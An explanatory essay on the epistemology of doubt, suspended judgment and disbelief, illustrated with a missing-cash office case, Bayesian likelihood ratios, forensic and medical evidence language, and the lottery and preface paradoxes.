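# Doubting a claim and knowing it false: what weak, discredited and missing evidence can show

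## Four responses to a claim, and how evidence changes confidence

Epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, distinguishes four ways of not accepting a claim that lacks good evidence: doubting it, suspending judgment on it, believing it false and knowing it false. These states need different evidence, and people move from one to another without noticing, in medicine and forensic work as well as in ordinary talk.

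Suppose cash goes missing from an office cash box, and one of the ten people with a key must have taken it. The manager then finds an unsigned note accusing one of them, Ruth. The note is poor evidence because it contains no details and the manager can't tell whether its author saw something, dislikes Ruth, or is guessing.

Four people read the accusation. The manager thinks Ruth probably didn't take the money but would not be shocked to learn that she did. This is doubt in the sense of leaning towards thinking a claim is false, though the word can also mean being undecided. The bookkeeper finds nothing to settle the matter and leaves it open, which is suspended judgment. Ruth's deskmate, who has worked beside her for years, believes she didn't do it. This is disbelief, which means believing a claim is false and is more than not believing it is true. The fourth reader is the thief, who knows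 that Ruth is innocent.

The four states overlap. The thief both disbelieves the accusation and knows it is false, and the manager can lean one way while leaving the question open. All four readers could honestly say that the note gives them no good reason to believe Ruth took the money, and the bookkeeper could add that she may well have taken it. So "I have no good reason to believe it" does not mean "it is false". The deskmate and the thief have more to go on than the note. The deskmate has known Ruth for years, and the thief remembers taking the money. The rest of this report is about what a person needs, besides poor evidence for a claim, to judge the claim false.

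### Not believing and disbelieving

English makes it easy to confuse not believing a claim with believing it is false. If people are told that Maya doesn't believe Hiroko is coming, most will conclude that Maya believes Hiroko is *not* coming. Linguists call this neg-raising, and Schiller points out in *What's your opinion?* that it happens with "believe" and "think" but not with "know". If Maya doesn't know that Hiroko is coming, nobody infers that she knows Hiroko isn't coming.

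The usual explanation is that listeners assume Maya has an opinion. If she believes one thing or the other, and she doesn't believe that Hiroko is coming, she must believe that Hiroko isn't coming. The reasoning is valid, but the assumption can be wrong, because there are plenty of questions on which nobody has an opinion. Schiller's examples include whether the number of stars in the universe is even. Yet the assumption is hard to drop. Schiller imagines a bettor who has just learned that three horses each have a one-in-three chance and who then says, "I don't think Gerald will win." This still sounds like an opinion about Gerald. On Schiller's account, such sentences answer a question about the speaker's opinion, and so presuppose that the speaker has one. A manager who tells the staff "I don't believe the note" will therefore seem to have cleared Ruth, whatever the manager meant.

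Some philosophers think the listeners are nearly right. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre, whose work Schiller builds on, hold that believing something requires only thinking it likely. On that view, anyone who has considered the accusation and finds it less likely than not already disbelieves it, so most of the difference between the manager and the deskmate disappears. The thief's knowledge would still go beyond disbelief.

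*Suspended Judgment* (Friedman 2013) offers a better model for Ruth's case. It treats disbelief in the standard way, as belief in the negation of a claim. One example is the claim that Friedman's mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. Before the question comes up, most people have no belief about it and have not suspended judgment either. When they consider it, they see that they have no evidence and suspend judgment. But someone who knows that the mother was living in Quebec, and that Quebec did not allow women on juries in 1970, can rule the claim out. Neither person has evidence for the claim, but the one who disbelieves it knows something separate that counts against it.

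Philosophers disagree about what suspending judgment is. A simple definition, good enough for most purposes, is having considered a claim and neither believing nor disbelieving it. Friedman thinks this requires too little, because someone who starts to think about the juror question but stops when the plumber arrives fits the definition without having suspended judgment. Friedman concludes that suspension is an attitude in its own right, a settled indecision. Guilielmo, in *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, defends a refined version of the older view, on which examining the claim must itself be the immediate cause of ending up without a belief. That condition would seem to exclude the plumber case. McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, reports general agreement that the neutral option is at least more than the absence of an attitude, since a rock has no attitudes but is not an agnostic.

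The bookkeeper looked into the question and stopped without reaching an answer, which plausibly counts as suspending judgment on any of these accounts. This is also a reasonable response. Archer, in *The Attitude of Agnosticism*, takes agnosticism to be the rational response when the evidence, competently considered, establishes neither the truth nor the falsity of a claim. On Friedman's account, the bookkeeper could favour one side and still be suspending judgment.

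### Credence and Bayes' rule

"Favouring one side" is vague, but numbers can make it more precise. A credence is a person's degree of confidence that a claim is true, on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80% confident has a credence of 0.8. A person's credence before considering a piece of evidence is their prior, and their credence afterwards is their posterior.

With ten keyholders and no reason to suspect one more than another, a natural prior for Ruth's guilt is 0.10. This prior relies on the Principle of Indifference, the rule that one should spread credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a long-running dispute over this principle. Objective Bayesians accept some such rule, while subjective Bayesians permit any prior that fits coherently with a person's other credences. By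 subjective Bayesian standards, a newcomer who starts at 0.01 for no particular reason makes no mistake. Bayes' rule determines how to get from a prior to a posterior, but not which prior to start with.

The size of that step depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a note like this one would turn up 3 times in 100 if Ruth had taken the money and 2 times in 100 if she hadn't, since grudges and bad guesses also produce notes. With these invented figures, the ratio is 1.5.

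The rule is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. With $H$ for "Ruth took the money" and $E$ for the appearance of the note:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

A prior of 0.10 gives odds of 0.10/0.90, or 1/9. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1/6. Dividing odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, here 1/7, or about 0.14.

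Counting cases gives the same result. In a thousand offices like this one, the person in Ruth's position is guilty in 100 and innocent in 900. Notes turn up in 3 of the 100 and in 18 of the 900, so 3 of the 21 notes are true.

So the note is evidence that Ruth took the money, even though a person who takes it into account should still think that she probably didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) distinguishes incremental evidence, which is the change a new item makes to a person's confidence, from total evidence, which is the confidence that all the evidence together supports. In its running example, an American picked at random from those alive on January 1, 2000 had a probability of about 0.009 of dying that year. Learning that the person was 75 or older raises this to 0.082. The likelihood ratio is about 10, much higher than the note's, yet roughly 92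 in 100 of these older people survived the year.

### Weak evidence, no evidence and evidence against

Evidence raises a credence if its likelihood ratio is above 1, lowers it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1. For illustration, the table counts a credence of 0.95 or more as believing a claim and one of 0.05 or less as disbelieving it, though philosophers disagree about whether to use such cut-offs. It shows how each of four findings, taken alone, affects a credence of 0.10. All the ratios are made up.

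| What turns up | Likelihood ratio | Credence that Ruth took the money |
|---|---|---|
| The unsigned note | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| A slip of paper listing all ten keyholders | 1 | 0.10 |
| A co-worker's vague memory that Ruth left early that day | 0.5 | 0.053 |
| Door records that place Ruth outside the building | 0.1 | 0.011 |

The note is weak evidence, and it moves the credence away from disbelief. The slip of paper is not evidence. The co-worker's memory is evidence against the accusation, but it leaves the credence just above 0.05, so evidence against a claim does not always justify disbelieving it.

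Forensic laboratories have had to explain these differences to juries. The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM, 2025) gives them a scale on which a ratio of 1 is "uninformative" and a ratio from 2 up to 100 is "limited support" for the proposition that a given person's DNA is in the sample. A ratio below 1 supports the rival proposition, that the DNA came from someone else. The guidelines tell laboratories to explain that limited support for one proposition is not support for its rival. They also advise against an "inconclusive zone" around 1, partly because a ratio slightly below 1 may help a defendant and should be reported. They recommend that a laboratory with a cut-off for reporting a person as excluded set it at 1/100 or lower, so a result can count against a person's presence in the sample and still fall well short of ruling that person out.

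In medicine, the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest" blurs these distinctions. Braithwaite (2020) criticizes it in *EBM's Six Dangerous Words*, noting that it appeared 3,055 times in the MEDLINE database when the essay was written. If evidence means a formal test of adequate size, there is no evidence that looking both ways before crossing a street reduces pedestrian deaths, because nobody has run such a test. Without a test there is no ratio to multiply by, so the credence stays at the prior, which in this case is very high. But doctors also use the phrase when studies have been inconclusive, and when studies have shown that a treatment has no benefit. Only this last use reports strong evidence against the treatment. Braithwaite worries that patients may lose a useful treatment because someone mistook "we don't know" for "it doesn't work".

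The word "unsubstantiated" causes the same confusion in workplaces. NAVEX, a company that runs reporting systems for employers, avoids it in its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) by defining an unsubstantiated report as one that an investigation proved inaccurate. It puts cases with insufficient information in a separate category and excludes them from the substantiation rate. The median organization substantiated, wholly or partly, 34% of anonymous reports in 2025, against 50% of named ones, so anonymity alone does not make an accusation worthless. These percentages are not likelihood ratios, since they depend on how often the people accused were guilty and on which cases investigators managed to resolve. Still, an accusation that raised a credence from 0.10 to 0.34 would have a ratio of about 4.6, and the note about Ruth, with a ratio of 1.5, is much weaker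 evidence.

The manager's credence in Ruth's guilt is 0.14 after reading the note. Lowering it to 0.05, the threshold for disbelief, would take further evidence that is about three times as probable if she is innocent as if she is guilty (a ratio of about 0.32). The door records would be more than enough. If they and the note are independent, the two ratios multiply to 0.15, and the credence falls to about 0.016.

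A low prior can also produce disbelief. If fifty people held keys instead of ten, the manager would start at 0.02, and the note would raise that only to 0.03. The manager would then disbelieve the accusation on the illustrative cut-off, even though the only evidence pointed towards Ruth's guilt. The disbelief would come from the number of keyholders, which the note was too weak to outweigh. An accusation with a ratio of 4.6 would have raised the credence to nearly 0.09, too high to count as disbelief.

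## What it is to doubt a claim

The manager and the bookkeeper could both say they have doubts about the accusation against Ruth. But the manager thinks she is probably innocent, while the bookkeeper hasn't settled on an answer. Rosa points out in *Doubt* that English speakers use different constructions with "doubt" to ascribe different attitudes. Three of these attitudes matter here, and only one involves leaning towards thinking the claim is false.

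### Doubting that, being in doubt whether, and having doubts

Guilielmo (2024), in *Doubt and suspension*, uses the example of a house that may be haunted to distinguish doubting that a claim is true from being in doubt whether it is. Someone who *doubts that* ghosts haunt the house will probably answer "no" when asked whether they do. They disbelieve the claim, or lean strongly towards disbelieving it. But if the owner keeps hearing strange noises at night and can't tell whether ghosts are making them, the owner is *in doubt whether* the house is haunted and can't honestly answer yes or no.

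A person can also *have doubts about* a claim while believing it. If the owner came to believe in the ghosts, and then noticed that the noises stop whenever the neighbours turn off their boiler, the owner might still believe in the ghosts, but with doubts. A lodger who believes there are no ghosts might also have doubts about that late at night.

The grammar supports these distinctions. Moon observes in *The Nature of Doubt and a New Puzzle about Belief* that it sounds contradictory to say that Fred believes it will rain tomorrow and doubts that it will. But it sounds fine to say that Fred believes it will rain, although he has a little doubt. The verb is also hard to weaken, since "I highly doubt it" is ordinary English and "I lowly doubt it" is not.

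According to Moon, the plural "doubts" can mean reasons not to believe something or moments of conscious doubt. Someone who has "been having a lot of doubts lately" may have only one reason, which keeps coming to mind. A reason not to believe a claim also need not be a reason to believe the opposite. In an example Moon takes from the philosopher John Pollock, an observer sees widgets that look red, then learns that red lights are shining on them. The lights are a reason to stop believing that the widgets are red, but not a reason to believe that they are some other colour.

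People can also doubt a belief deliberately. Schoenfield's *Deferring to Doubt* (2022) describes this as setting the belief aside and examining how things look without it. Sometimes a person sees that, from this perspective, they ought to abandon the belief, but they keep believing it.

### Is being in doubt the same as suspending judgment?

The owner who can't say yes or no seems to be in the same position as the bookkeeper, who suspended judgment about Ruth. Guilielmo argues that there is no substantial difference between being in doubt whether a claim is true and being in a state of suspended judgment about it. This view is unusual. For example, Friedman (2017) remarks in passing in *Why Suspend Judging?* that doubt and suspension are not identical.

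Part of Guilielmo's case is that for centuries philosophers described doubt in terms that philosophers now use to define suspension. In a 1713 dialogue by Berkeley, one character asks whether doubting means accepting the affirmative or the negative side of a question. The other replies that it means neither, but a "suspense between the two sides". Bolzano held that we are in doubt when a proposition seems just as probable to us as its opposite.

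Scholastic philosophers, in a tradition that goes back to Thomas Aquinas, divided doubt by its grounds. In *negative doubt*, a person has no reasons on either side. In Guilielmo's example, Kate has to say from a photograph whether a large crowd has an odd or even number of people. In *positive doubt*, a person has reasons on both sides, and they balance. For example, Edmund sees a figure in a shop window one evening and takes it for a man, then wonders whether it is a dummy. He wavers until he moves closer or waves at it.

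The other part of the case is about what makes each state reasonable. Philosophers now commonly accept that people may suspend judgment on an ordinary question when they have no evidence either way, and that doing so is rational when the evidence is balanced. Guilielmo illustrates this with an urn of 100 balls, some red and some white. People who know nothing about the mix may suspend judgment on whether the next ball will be red, and so may people who know there are 50 of each. Doubt seems reasonable in the same two situations, and is called negative when there is no evidence and positive when the evidence is balanced.

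This doesn't prove that the states are identical, because the same evidence could bear on two different attitudes. Guilielmo admits this possibility but thinks it unlikely, and adds that a theory with one state is simpler than one with two. The historical evidence, which suggests that recent philosophers have been studying an old state under a new name, is probably the stronger half of the argument.

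But some of the old definitions don't fit Ruth's case well. Nine of the ten keyholders are innocent, so the bookkeeper has reasons, and they favour Ruth. Rickaby, whose 1888 textbook Guilielmo quotes, defines both kinds of doubt as an "equipoise of the mind". By that definition the bookkeeper has suspended judgment without being in doubt, at least if people can suspend judgment while favouring one side, as Friedman allows. Sharpe's looser definition, in the *Catholic Encyclopedia* in 1909, avoids this result by tracing negative doubt to a lack of *sufficient* evidence on either side. The bookkeeper can say that the number of keys is not sufficient evidence to clear anyone in particular. Guilielmo's view needs a definition like this to cover such cases.

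High stakes raise another difficulty. Some philosophers hold that a person needs more evidence for a belief when a mistake would be serious. Someone whose evidence points to Smith as the criminal might then have to suspend judgment because a false belief would be disastrous. But this person leans towards Smith's guilt and is only holding back, which doesn't sound like being in doubt. Guilielmo replies that holding back is an action, whereas doubt is a state in which a person can't make up their mind on the evidence they have.

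McGrath draws a similar distinction for other reasons. On McGrath's account, to suspend judgment is to put it off until later, which is different from having a neutral opinion, which McGrath calls agnosticism. One of McGrath's examples is a patient with suspicious spots on the skin, whose earlier spots have always been harmless and who will get a definitive test result in a few days. The patient has good reason to think that the new spots are benign and also has good reason to wait, and waiting doesn't make the patient agnostic. So Guilielmo's reply works, but it shows that "suspending judgment" is ambiguous too. In *How should we ascribe the third stance?*, Rosa recommends "in doubt as to whether" as the best description of the neutral attitude, ahead of both "suspends judgment" and "is agnostic".

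Doubt can also have a characteristic feeling. Hookway, drawing on the American philosopher Charles Peirce, holds that real doubt involves anxiety about one's own grasp of a question. If suspended judgment involves no such feeling, then it is different from doubt. Guilielmo says only that it is too early to assume a difference, which isn't much of an answer. Kate's case provides a better one, because she is in doubt about whether the number of people in the crowd is odd or even, and it is hard to imagine her being anxious about it.

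### What suspending judgment consists in

Friedman's account of suspension as a questioning attitude raises another objection to Guilielmo. Friedman argues that people suspend judgment on a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. Inquiry in this sense need not involve any activity. It means having the question on one's agenda, which involves wanting, at least slightly, to settle it and being alert to information that bears on it. On this account, if doubt is not a questioning attitude, it can't be the same as suspension.

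But doubt may well be a questioning attitude. Guilielmo cites Peter Abelard, who wrote that doubting leads people to question, and John Henry Newman, who wrote that an inquirer "is in doubt where the truth lies". Friedman's own paper gives Guilielmo some support, since it quotes Peirce's claim that doubt "stimulates us to inquiry until it is destroyed" and proposes that suspension has the same tendency.

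Friedman starts by asking why anyone would suspend judgment at all. Poor evidence is a reason not to believe or disbelieve a claim, but a person could avoid both by having no attitude to the claim. Friedman answers that people suspend judgment in order to inquire.

Part of the evidence comes from sentences such as "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won", which sound terrible. People do sometimes wonder about things they know. In Friedman's example, someone forgets for a day that a colleague is on leave in Paris and wonders why she missed a talk. But that person is mistakenly treating a closed question as open. Friedman explains this by saying that all wondering and curiosity involve suspended judgment, which conflicts with knowledge. Friedman also argues that suspension and inquiry stop making sense at the same moment. Once people learn that Thomas Jefferson never owned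 a Ferrari, it makes no sense for them to wonder what colour it was or to suspend judgment about its colour.

It is less clear that everyone who suspends judgment is inquiring. Raleigh, in *Suspending is Believing*, gives the example of whether the universe sprang into existence ten minutes ago, complete with fake fossils and false memories. A person might be agnostic about this because no evidence could settle it, and so not aim to settle it. Friedman thinks people can remain curious about a question they have no hope of answering, such as exactly how many times Henry VIII ate custard in 1512. Friedman also suspects that someone with no interest in a question has no attitude towards it.

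Raleigh finds this unconvincing for people who have concluded that nobody can discover whether God exists. They think the question has an answer, and their agnosticism is a considered position. Saying that they are still open to new evidence doesn't help, because people are also open to new evidence about things they already know. Raleigh seems right about this.

Raleigh and Friedman agree that suspending judgment takes more than considering a question and having no belief about the answer. Refusing to form a belief isn't enough either. Friedman imagines an arachnophobe who resists all beliefs about whether spiders have good eyesight because thinking about spiders is unbearable. This person is only avoiding the subject, and isn't agnostic about spiders' eyesight.

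On Raleigh's own account, people suspend judgment on a claim when they believe they cannot yet tell from their evidence whether it is true, and neither believe nor disbelieve it for that reason. Someone who believes they can't tell, but is neutral only because they got bored with the question, has no opinion on it and is not suspending judgment.

The main argument for this account is that evidence can make suspending judgment reasonable or unreasonable. Evidence bears on beliefs and guesses in a way it doesn't bear on hoping or imagining, because beliefs and guesses take a position on how things are. If suspending judgment took no position on anything, it would be hard to explain why evidence should matter to it. For Raleigh, it takes a position on what one can currently tell. This makes suspension a rather sophisticated state, and Raleigh accepts that a toddler or a dog can be uncertain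 without being agnostic. The account is close to Robert Flint's 1903 account of *doubt*, on which to doubt is to believe there is no warrant for a firm decision. Guilielmo counts such parallels as further support for treating doubt and suspension as the same state.

The three accounts describe the bookkeeper in Ruth's case differently. On one, the bookkeeper has considered the accusation without believing or disbelieving it. On another, the bookkeeper is keeping the question open, and on the third, the bookkeeper believes that the evidence doesn't allow an answer. None of these descriptions includes any lean towards Ruth's innocence. Raleigh's account makes the role of poor evidence especially clear, because the note is so poor that it gives the bookkeeper an excellent reason to think "I can't tell from this whether Ruth did it". But that is a belief about the evidence, and it would be just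 as justified if Ruth were guilty.

### Disbelieving a claim and still having doubts

The deskmate believes that Ruth is innocent. Whether the deskmate could also have doubts about this depends on what it is to have a doubt. A natural answer is that people have some doubt about anything they are not fully confident of.

Moon rejects this answer with an example. A teacher walks into a classroom and, without reflecting, comes to believe that a chair is tilted, that attendance is good and that the class clown is there. The teacher seems to have no doubt about any of this. Yet the teacher could be more confident that attendance is good, for instance after taking the roll and finding the best attendance of the semester. So people can have no doubt about something without being fully confident of it.

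If the student who looks like the class clown now says he is the clown's twin brother, the teacher may begin to have some doubt. According to Moon, the change is that the teacher now believes the student might not be the clown. Roughly, to have doubt about something one believes is to believe that one might be wrong. "Might" here refers to what a person's information leaves open, as when someone leaving home thinks that the stove might be on.

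Moon adds an exception for possibilities that a person regards as insignificant. Suppose all the world's mathematicians agree that a theorem is true. Someone could accept that aliens might have infected the mathematicians with a virus that causes mathematical errors, and still have no doubt about the theorem. In Moon's final account, people have some doubt about a claim if they believe it might be false and do not believe that this possibility is insignificant.

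By this definition, people can disbelieve a claim and still have some doubt that it is false, without being irrational. If the deskmate believes that Ruth is innocent but thinks she might have taken the money, and doesn't dismiss that possibility, the deskmate disbelieves the accusation and has some doubt about Ruth's innocence.

Knowledge is harder to combine with doubt. Moon suggests that a possibility of error is significant if it is serious enough to prevent a person from knowing. If so, anyone who knows that a claim is false faces no significant possibility that it is true. But whether they have doubts depends on whether they believe the possibility is significant, and they can be mistaken about that. A guard might learn from the door records that Ruth was outside the building when the money disappeared, then worry that evening about having misread the date, despite having read it correctly.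 If the guard still knows that Ruth is innocent, then a person can know that a claim is false while having misplaced doubts about whether it is. One could object that the worry destroys the knowledge, and Moon's definition of doubt doesn't settle whether it does. The definition does rule out having doubts while dismissing the possibility of error as insignificant.

The guard's doubts are about whether the accusation is *false*. A person can more easily doubt that it is true while knowing it false. Moon considers an atheist who is certain that God does not exist. It sounds odd to say that this atheist has some doubt that God exists, but right to say that the atheist doesn't *just* doubt that God exists, but is certain that God does not. Moon takes this as evidence that doubt is present in such cases, and explains the oddness by saying that listeners expect speakers to make the strongest statement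 they can. By the same reasoning, the thief doubts that Ruth took the money. "I doubt it" can therefore be true whether it is said by the manager, who is guessing from the number of keys, or by the thief, who remembers the theft.

### From "there is room for doubt" to "it is false"

Suppose a colleague now argues that there is room for doubt about the accusation, that it is therefore doubtful, and that the staff should conclude it is false. Each step sounds only slightly stronger than the last, but the colleague has changed the meaning of "doubtful" without adding any evidence about Ruth. "There is room for doubt" usually means that a person could reasonably be in doubt whether the accusation is true, or have doubts about it. To reach the conclusion, the colleague has to take "doubtful" to mean that people should doubt *that* it is true.

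Being in doubt about a claim can't support the conclusion that it is false, because the doubt applies equally to its negation. Friedman assumes that a person who suspends judgment on a claim also suspends judgment on its negation. The bookkeeper is in doubt whether Ruth took the money, and so is also in doubt whether she didn't. If this were a reason to judge that she didn't take it, it would be an equally good reason to judge that she did. Doubts about the note don't have to favour her innocence either. They may be like the red lights on the widgets, which give the observer no reason to think that the widgets are another colour.

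*What is Doubt and When is it Reasonable?* (2020) quotes Descartes's resolution to reject "as if absolutely false" anything he could imagine the least doubt about, to see whether anything indubitable was left. Treating a claim as false in a search for certainty is different from finding out that it is false. In the office case, Descartes would have to reject both the accusation and the claim that Ruth is innocent.

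Only people who doubt *that* Ruth took the money lean towards thinking she is innocent, and they need a reason to do so. The manager has one, because nine other people had keys. The note's weakness is not a reason, since even a weak note slightly raised the manager's credence in her guilt.

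## Probability thresholds for belief and disbelief

The manager's credence that Ruth took the money is 0.14, but the manager wouldn't be shocked to learn that she did. Ruth's deskmate is more confident that she is innocent, and believes that she is. If the two differ only in how confident they are, then at some level of confidence, leaning towards her innocence becomes believing in it. Philosophers disagree about whether there is such a level and, if there is, where it lies.

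### The Lockean thesis

According to the Lockean thesis, a rational person believes a claim if and only if their credence in it is high enough. *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999) traces the idea to John Locke and credits Richard Foley (1992) with developing it.

Let $t$ be the threshold for belief. A person's credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1, so someone who believes a claim when their credence in it is at least $t$ disbelieves it when their credence is at most $1 - t$, and suspends judgment in between. If $t$ is 0.95, the disbelief threshold is 0.05.

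Some philosophers offer this as an account of what belief is. Others, as Keefe (2024) explains in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, mean only that a rational person's beliefs and credences are related in this way. The second, more modest claim is enough to work out what a piece of evidence justifies.

Suppose the money went missing on either Thursday or Friday, and the manager gives each day a credence of 0.50. A cleaner then says that the cash box felt light on Thursday night, though she isn't sure. If her report lowers the manager's credence in Friday to 0.30, the manager doubts that the money went on Friday but is far from disbelieving it. The report had a likelihood ratio of about 0.43 for Friday against Thursday. Lowering the credence from 0.30 to 0.05 would take further evidence about eight times as probable if the money went on Thursday as if it went on Friday.

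On these thresholds, the manager is also suspending judgment about Ruth, because a credence of 0.14 lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Someone with a credence of 0.50 would be suspending judgment too, so the two would differ in their credences but not in what they believe.

### Deriving a threshold from the value of being right

Nothing in the Lockean thesis favours 0.95 over 0.90. One way to get a number is to treat believing a claim as a bet. Let $R$ be the value of believing something true and $W$ the cost of believing something false, with suspended judgment scoring 0. A person with credence $c$ in a claim can expect to gain $cR$ from believing it and to lose $(1-c)W$. Believing is better than suspending judgment when the gain is larger:

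$$cR > (1-c)W, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad c > \frac{W}{R+W}$$

Disbelieving the claim means betting on its negation, so the person should disbelieve it when $c$ is below $R/(R+W)$. The thresholds for belief and disbelief add up to 1. At exactly either threshold, betting and suspending judgment are equally good.

In an example from Dorst's *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, a false belief is twice as bad as a true belief is good, so the threshold for belief is 2/3. If a false belief is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 0.95. The table shows what a few such ratios imply for three claims: that the money went on Friday, that Ruth took it, and that a given ticket will win a 100-ticket lottery.

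| Cost of a false belief, if a true one is worth 1 | Believe above | Disbelieve below | Friday (0.30) | Ruth (0.14) | Lottery ticket (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | disbelieve | disbelieve | disbelieve |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | suspend | suspend | disbelieve |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.05 | suspend | suspend | disbelieve |
| 199 | 0.995 | 0.005 | suspend | suspend | suspend |

Dorst argues that a false belief must be worse than a true belief is good. If the value of a true belief, $R$, were greater than the badness of a false one, $W$, a person could come out ahead by believing both that the next toss of a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails, since one of the two beliefs is sure to be true. That would be absurd, so $W$ must be greater than $R$, and the belief threshold must be above one half.

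Dorst uses this reasoning to defend the Lockean thesis itself, starting from epistemic utility theory, which holds that rational attitudes are the ones a person can expect to be most accurate, given their credences. If the accuracy of a set of beliefs is the sum of the scores for each belief, the person should believe only the claims with a favourable expected score, which gives the Lockean thesis with a fixed threshold. Dorst argues that each claim still has a threshold if the value of a belief depends on what else the person believes, provided the order in which they consider questions doesn't affect what they may rationally believe.

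The argument works only if there is no separate requirement that a person's beliefs be consistent, or that they believe what follows from their other beliefs. Dorst notes that earlier philosophers, including Hempel and Levi, also asked what a person should believe given how good it is to be right and how bad it is to be wrong. But they required beliefs to be closed under deduction, and according to Dorst, only this requirement kept them from reaching the Lockean thesis. Readers who think consistency matters for its own sake can therefore reject the argument at its first step.

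The derivation also doesn't establish which threshold is correct. A threshold of 0.95 follows from treating error as 19 times as bad as truth is good, and that ratio needs justifying as much as the threshold does. But the derivation does help explain some disagreements. Two people can agree on all the evidence about Ruth, and on the credence it supports, and still disagree about whether to disbelieve the accusation because one of them minds error more. These judgments about error concern only accuracy; losses of money or reputation raise further questions.

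### Thresholds that move with the question

A single threshold for all claims fits badly with how people talk. Dorst is willing to think that a coin will land heads at least once in three tosses (a probability of 0.875), but not that a new particle exists when a study gives it a 0.9 chance. In a race where three horses have chances of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, people readily say they think the favourite will win.

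Dorst's explanation is that a question changes what people have reason to care about getting right. Suppose Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people hold one each. If asked "Who do you think will win?", most people would answer "Steve", although his chance is only 0.48. The question invites them to name someone without worrying too much about being wrong. If it lowers the penalty for wrongly naming a winner from 2 to 0.923, the threshold falls from 2/3 to just under 0.48, so Steve's chance is high enough. If asked instead whether Steve will win or lose, the same people would say that he'll lose, even though they have learned nothing new.

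After reading the note, the manager has a credence of 0.14 that Ruth took the money and about 0.095 for each of the other nine keyholders. If the police ask for a best guess about who took it, the manager will have to name Ruth. On Dorst's account, the manager then counts, in that conversation, as thinking that Ruth did it, and so as disbelieving that she is innocent. This is odd, because the manager's credence that she is innocent is 0.86.

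Dorst argues that the thesis still has content even if thresholds can move this much, because thresholds depend on the priorities of a conversation and must meet some formal constraints. Without these limits, someone who believes in the new particle on Mondays but not on Tuesdays could simply have a lower threshold on Mondays. One constraint is that no rational person can believe both a claim and its negation in the same context, however low the threshold for one of them goes.

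Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) also set a low threshold in *Belief is weak*, where they hold that believing a claim requires only thinking it likely. On their view, someone whose probability for a claim has fallen from 0.50 to 0.30 already disbelieves it. But this disbelief doesn't justify asserting that the claim is false, because they think assertion requires something closer to complete confidence. The manager would be entitled to say "I don't think it was Friday", but not to tell the police "It wasn't Friday".

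Clarke replies in *Strong Belief is Ordinary* that other everyday expressions attribute a stronger kind of belief. Dorst thinks the stronger state is being sure, and that being sure, rather than believing, rules out the alternatives and lets people use a claim as a premise. So the dispute is partly about which state to call "belief". Nobody in the dispute thinks a credence of 0.14 entitles the manager to tell the staff that Ruth is innocent. A higher threshold, such as 0.95, is closer to what people want when they ask whether someone has been cleared, but it has its own problems.

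### A hundred tickets and three hundred claims

In the lottery paradox, a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. The credence that ticket 1 will win is 0.01, so a person with a disbelief threshold of 0.05 disbelieves that it will win. The same goes for every other ticket. But the person is certain that some ticket will win, and so knows that one of these 100 disbeliefs is mistaken.

The office with fifty keyholders is a lottery of the same kind. At a credence of 0.02, the manager disbelieves that Ruth took the money. By the same reasoning, the manager would disbelieve it of each of the other forty-nine, including the thief, so if this disbelief is enough to clear Ruth, it is enough to clear all fifty.

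The accuracy argument allows such beliefs. If a true belief scores 1 and a false one scores −19, then disbelieving that each of the 100 tickets will win scores 99 for the losing tickets and −19 for the winner, a total of 80. Suspending judgment on all of them scores 0. A person who cares only about accuracy, by this measure, should therefore accept one certain mistake to gain 99 correct beliefs. With 20 tickets, both policies score 0, and with ten keyholders, disbelieving every accusation scores −10.

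The preface paradox starts from a set of claims that could all be true. In Keefe's version, Annie has written a carefully researched book and believes every statement in it. But she knows that authors are fallible, and says in the preface that at least one of her statements is probably wrong. If the book makes 300 claims, each with a credence of 0.99, and errors in them are independent, the probability that all 300 are true is $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049. So Annie believes each claim but disbelieves their conjunction, the claim that they are all true. At least one of these attitudes must be mistaken, but the only mistake may be her disbelief in the conjunction.

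Annie has no particular reason to distrust any of her claims, but her attitude to their conjunction changes gradually as more claims are added. She can believe the conjunction of any five (probability 0.951) but not of six (0.941). She suspends judgment on conjunctions of 6 to 298 claims and disbelieves longer ones.

The numbers assume that the errors are independent. If all of Annie's claims came from one archive and would be true or false together, the conjunction could be nearly as probable as each claim. She disbelieves the conjunction because it could be false in many separate ways.

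### What to give up

Both paradoxes rely on closure under conjunction, the principle that a person who rationally believes two claims can also rationally believe their conjunction. Foley rejects this principle, and Keefe agrees. Small chances of error add up, so it can be rational to believe each of many claims while disbelieving that all of them are true.

The drawback is that people can no longer freely reason from what they believe. This affects the process of elimination, one of the most common ways of using disbelief. Suppose an investigation lowers the manager's credence in the guilt of each of the other nine keyholders to 0.04. For each of the nine, the manager now disbelieves that this person took the money, and is certain that one of the ten did. It follows logically that Ruth took it. But the nine small chances add up to 0.36, so the manager's credence in Ruth's guilt should be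 0.64, well short of belief. An investigator who crossed off nine names and accused the tenth would be wrong about a third of the time.

Keefe thinks people can live with this by being careful about how many beliefs they combine, and compares the problem to a line of people, each very slightly shorter than the last. If the first person is tall, it is safe to say the same of the next few, but not of everyone in the line. Similarly, it is safe to combine two or three well-supported beliefs, but not 300. In the office, it would be better to add up the remaining chances than to count the names crossed off.

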